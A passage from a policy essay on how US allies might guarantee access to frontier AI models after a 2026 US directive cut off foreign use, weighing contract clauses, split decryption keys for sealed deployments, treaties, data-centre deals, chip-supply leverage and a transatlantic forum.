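That argument has some force for a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis of the June directive novel and uncertain. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules restrict the "release" of technology, but a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has also classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that users can extract the technology through distillation, but the mere possibility of access has not counted as release before.

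A sealed local deployment best protects a partner from a remote shutdown, but it has weaker legal protection. Because the supplier physically sends the weights abroad, this is the arrangement that the supplier state can most easily forbid before delivery. The same problem would arise if an AI company copied Microsoft's plan and stored its weights in Switzerland.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the June directive, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks cooperation may get faster results than litigation. A good clause would therefore leave the supplier free to negotiate, while still requiring it to ask for a temporary court order within a day or two. The clause should also name the models it covers. Microsoft's promise concerns orders to stop "cloud operations", which might not include an order to withdraw a single model.

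Microsoft has similarly promised to challenge government demands for European public-sector data where it has a legal basis to do so, and to compensate customers if it discloses their data in violation of EU law. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel add that staff in Europe must approve and monitor remote access by Microsoft's engineers, which is recorded in a log that reveals tampering. An ally could ask an AI supplier for the same commitments. But ITPro's *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments* reports that Microsoft has told a court it "cannot guarantee" French customers' data sovereignty if the US government demands access under the CLOUD Act.

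### Keys that need two holders

Courts and penalties take effect after a breach, but splitting a key among several holders can prevent some breaches. If the model runs on a sealed machine in the partner's building, the supplier, the partner and the overseers could each hold one piece of the key that decrypts the weights. Any two pieces would be enough to restore the key.

A standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses a straight line. Let the key be a number k. The software picks a random slope a and calculates points on the line

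f(x) = k + ax,

using arithmetic in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a large prime. The supplier receives f(1), the partner f(2) and the overseers f(3). A single point is consistent with every possible k, so its holder learns nothing about the key. Two points determine the whole line. The partner and the overseers, for example, can calculate k = 3f(2) − 2f(3) without the supplier. The machine has to do this inside its protected memory, or somebody could copy the key.

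The partner could then restart the model after a power cut even if the supplier refused, as long as the overseers agreed. If the partner had misused the model, the supplier and the overseers could both withhold their pieces of the key. This would affect a machine that is already running only if the software required the key again at intervals, perhaps every 90 days. The machine could also require two of the three parties to sign any command to stop or update it. The overseers would have to keep their piece where the partner could reach it in wartime.

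No arrangement of keys can force a supplier to answer queries on machines it owns, so this protection works only for sealed deployments. A supplier that gave up its power to stop a machine also couldn't obey an order like the one in June, so it would want written permission from the supplier state before delivering the machine.

### Agreements between governments

Written permission is most useful to the partner if the supplier state cannot withdraw it at will. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The president can make an executive agreement much faster, but a later president can usually leave it just as fast. Congress could make either harder to undo by writing an exemption for the partner into export law. As a precedent, in 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Britain and Australia from export licences under the AUKUS pact.

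The partner's own courts can also overturn an agreement. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, notes that the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

A government that breaks such an agreement usually cannot be sued without its consent. The other side's main remedy is to suspend its own obligations, as the EU could do with the bank records it lets the US Treasury obtain. An ally that wants to enforce an AI agreement therefore has to provide something that the supplier state, or at least the supplier, would miss.

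### Data centres in exchange for access

In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that allies give American companies cheap or guaranteed energy for new data centres. In return, the companies would promise by contract to always provide their most advanced models. A company that broke this promise would lose power to a data centre it had paid for. Such a deal does well on the deterrence condition, at least against the company, because a cut-off of model access is certain to come to light, the penalty is large, and the ally can impose it without going to court.

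In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht defined the promise as parity with the American commercial market. If a model such as Fable 5 went on sale in the United States, the host country could buy it too. He thinks a country that could offer about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would have a strong basis for a deal. The leading companies are short of computing capacity, and they may also want to depend less on a single country, where local opposition could delay new data centres.

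Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with Washington, partly because the companies need the capacity more urgently. The American government also tends to bring unrelated disputes into technology deals. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States ran into trouble after Washington brought up food safety standards in December 2025. But a company with contracts and data centres abroad has a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions, which gives the ally an advocate there.

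The proposal's weakness is that export-control law overrides the contract. If Washington orders a company to stop serving foreigners, the company has to obey, and an ally that cut off the company's electricity would be punishing it for the US government's decision. Cutting off the power helps the ally only if the company can persuade the government to reverse the order. By July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

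Leicht calls the June directive a "red herring" in this debate. Nobody could use Fable 5 during the suspension, so American customers had no advantage. But the order covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say it may collect this information. It might therefore be able to apply a similar order to foreigners alone. Leicht was speaking on 19 June, according to the podcast's host, Tom Reed. A week later, the American government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American partners, but to no foreign ones.

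Reed objected that the companies would be powerless if the government intervened when access mattered most. Leicht replied that commercial parity is mainly insurance against economic disadvantage. He thinks the government is unlikely to have serious security concerns about a model that any American business can buy. He expects that allies will also have to meet security standards for restricted models and government use, probably set by Washington and covering ties to China. His proposal could therefore help an ally's businesses and perhaps its civilian ministries, but its armed forces would need a separate agreement.

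Nobody seems to have made a deal like this yet. Leicht saw the beginnings of one in a Norwegian data-centre project, but negotiators settled it before guaranteed access became urgent. Chatham House recommends a broader version, in which countries trade their specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing infrastructure.

The British government came closest in October 2026 with HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). The government plans to give strategic data centres faster grid connections if they pass certain tests. One test is whether they provide secure access to computing power for Britain's critical services, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026). A data centre could pass this test without guaranteeing Britain access to any particular model.

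### Leverage over the chip supply chain

Even with all these remedies, the supplier's side can enforce the terms more easily than the partner can. The supplier or its government can end a service within hours, and the partner has no equally strong response. Withholding fees matters little to a superpower, and cutting the power to a data centre hurts the company before it hurts the government.

The usual reply is that American AI also depends on the allies. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, relays Judith Dada's list from The Economist, which includes the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, as well as South Korean memory, Japanese semiconductor equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. The German Marshall Fund argues that no credible export-control regime for advanced AI can work without such countries. Leicht suggests that a coalition could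 threaten to limit these supplies, though his aim is to obtain chips for a joint allied model.

This leverage is real but slow. If ASML stopped deliveries tomorrow, American data centres would keep running, and the shortage would appear only later, as chip factories failed to expand. The threat might influence a year-long dispute, but it couldn't restore access to a model in the first week of a war. Stopping deliveries would also cost the allies export revenue and leave fewer new chips for everyone, including themselves.

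Washington could retaliate too. Brookings points out that American export rules reach some semiconductor equipment made abroad with American technology. If a Dutch company withheld a machine from an American customer, the rules could not force delivery, but they could stop the company from selling the machine to China instead. Leicht also thinks the United States might impose tariffs or withhold intelligence. Each ally's position is fragile on its own, so guywj favours pooling them, but no such coalition has ever formed.

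Lost sales may restrain the supplier state more than threats do. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance drove foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology. The Obama administration eventually declassified many documents, and in 2014 it added safeguards for foreign intelligence surveillance. Kerry expects the June directive to cause similar distrust when some 46 countries are already publicly funding about 135 AI projects of their own. But customers can only react to what they know about, so the supplier state would lose no sales over a secretly altered answer unless somebody proved the alteration.

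### A transatlantic forum

Allies could respond together more easily if they had a regular forum for such disputes. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, where governments would resolve differences over export controls before these disagreements damaged relations. The group would build on a planned EU-US agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules, and on two existing initiatives, the Trusted Tech Alliance and Pax Silica. The German Marshall Fund considers the older multilateral export-control regimes unsuitable because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly.

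Nothing quite like the proposed group exists. Pax Silica includes 24 governments, according to Kerry, but it deals with AI supply-chain security. In June, RUSI listed several other possible venues, including the network of national AI security institutes, and found that none had taken charge of governments' access to models. That month the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked G7 leaders for an American-led coalition with binding rules on matters including such access. The German Marshall Fund proposed the working group in July, but neither Washington nor Brussels appears to have set it up.

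A forum that meets only after a cut-off would be of limited use, since Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply in June. Members could agree in advance that, except in a safety emergency, each government will give the others two weeks' notice before it restricts a model they use. They could also agree on a joint response to a breach, which would be more credible than a threat from one ally. The German Marshall Fund hopes that transatlantic talks will lead to a global coalition. Without Japan and South Korea, the group would lack two of the countries with the most leverage over the chip supply chain.
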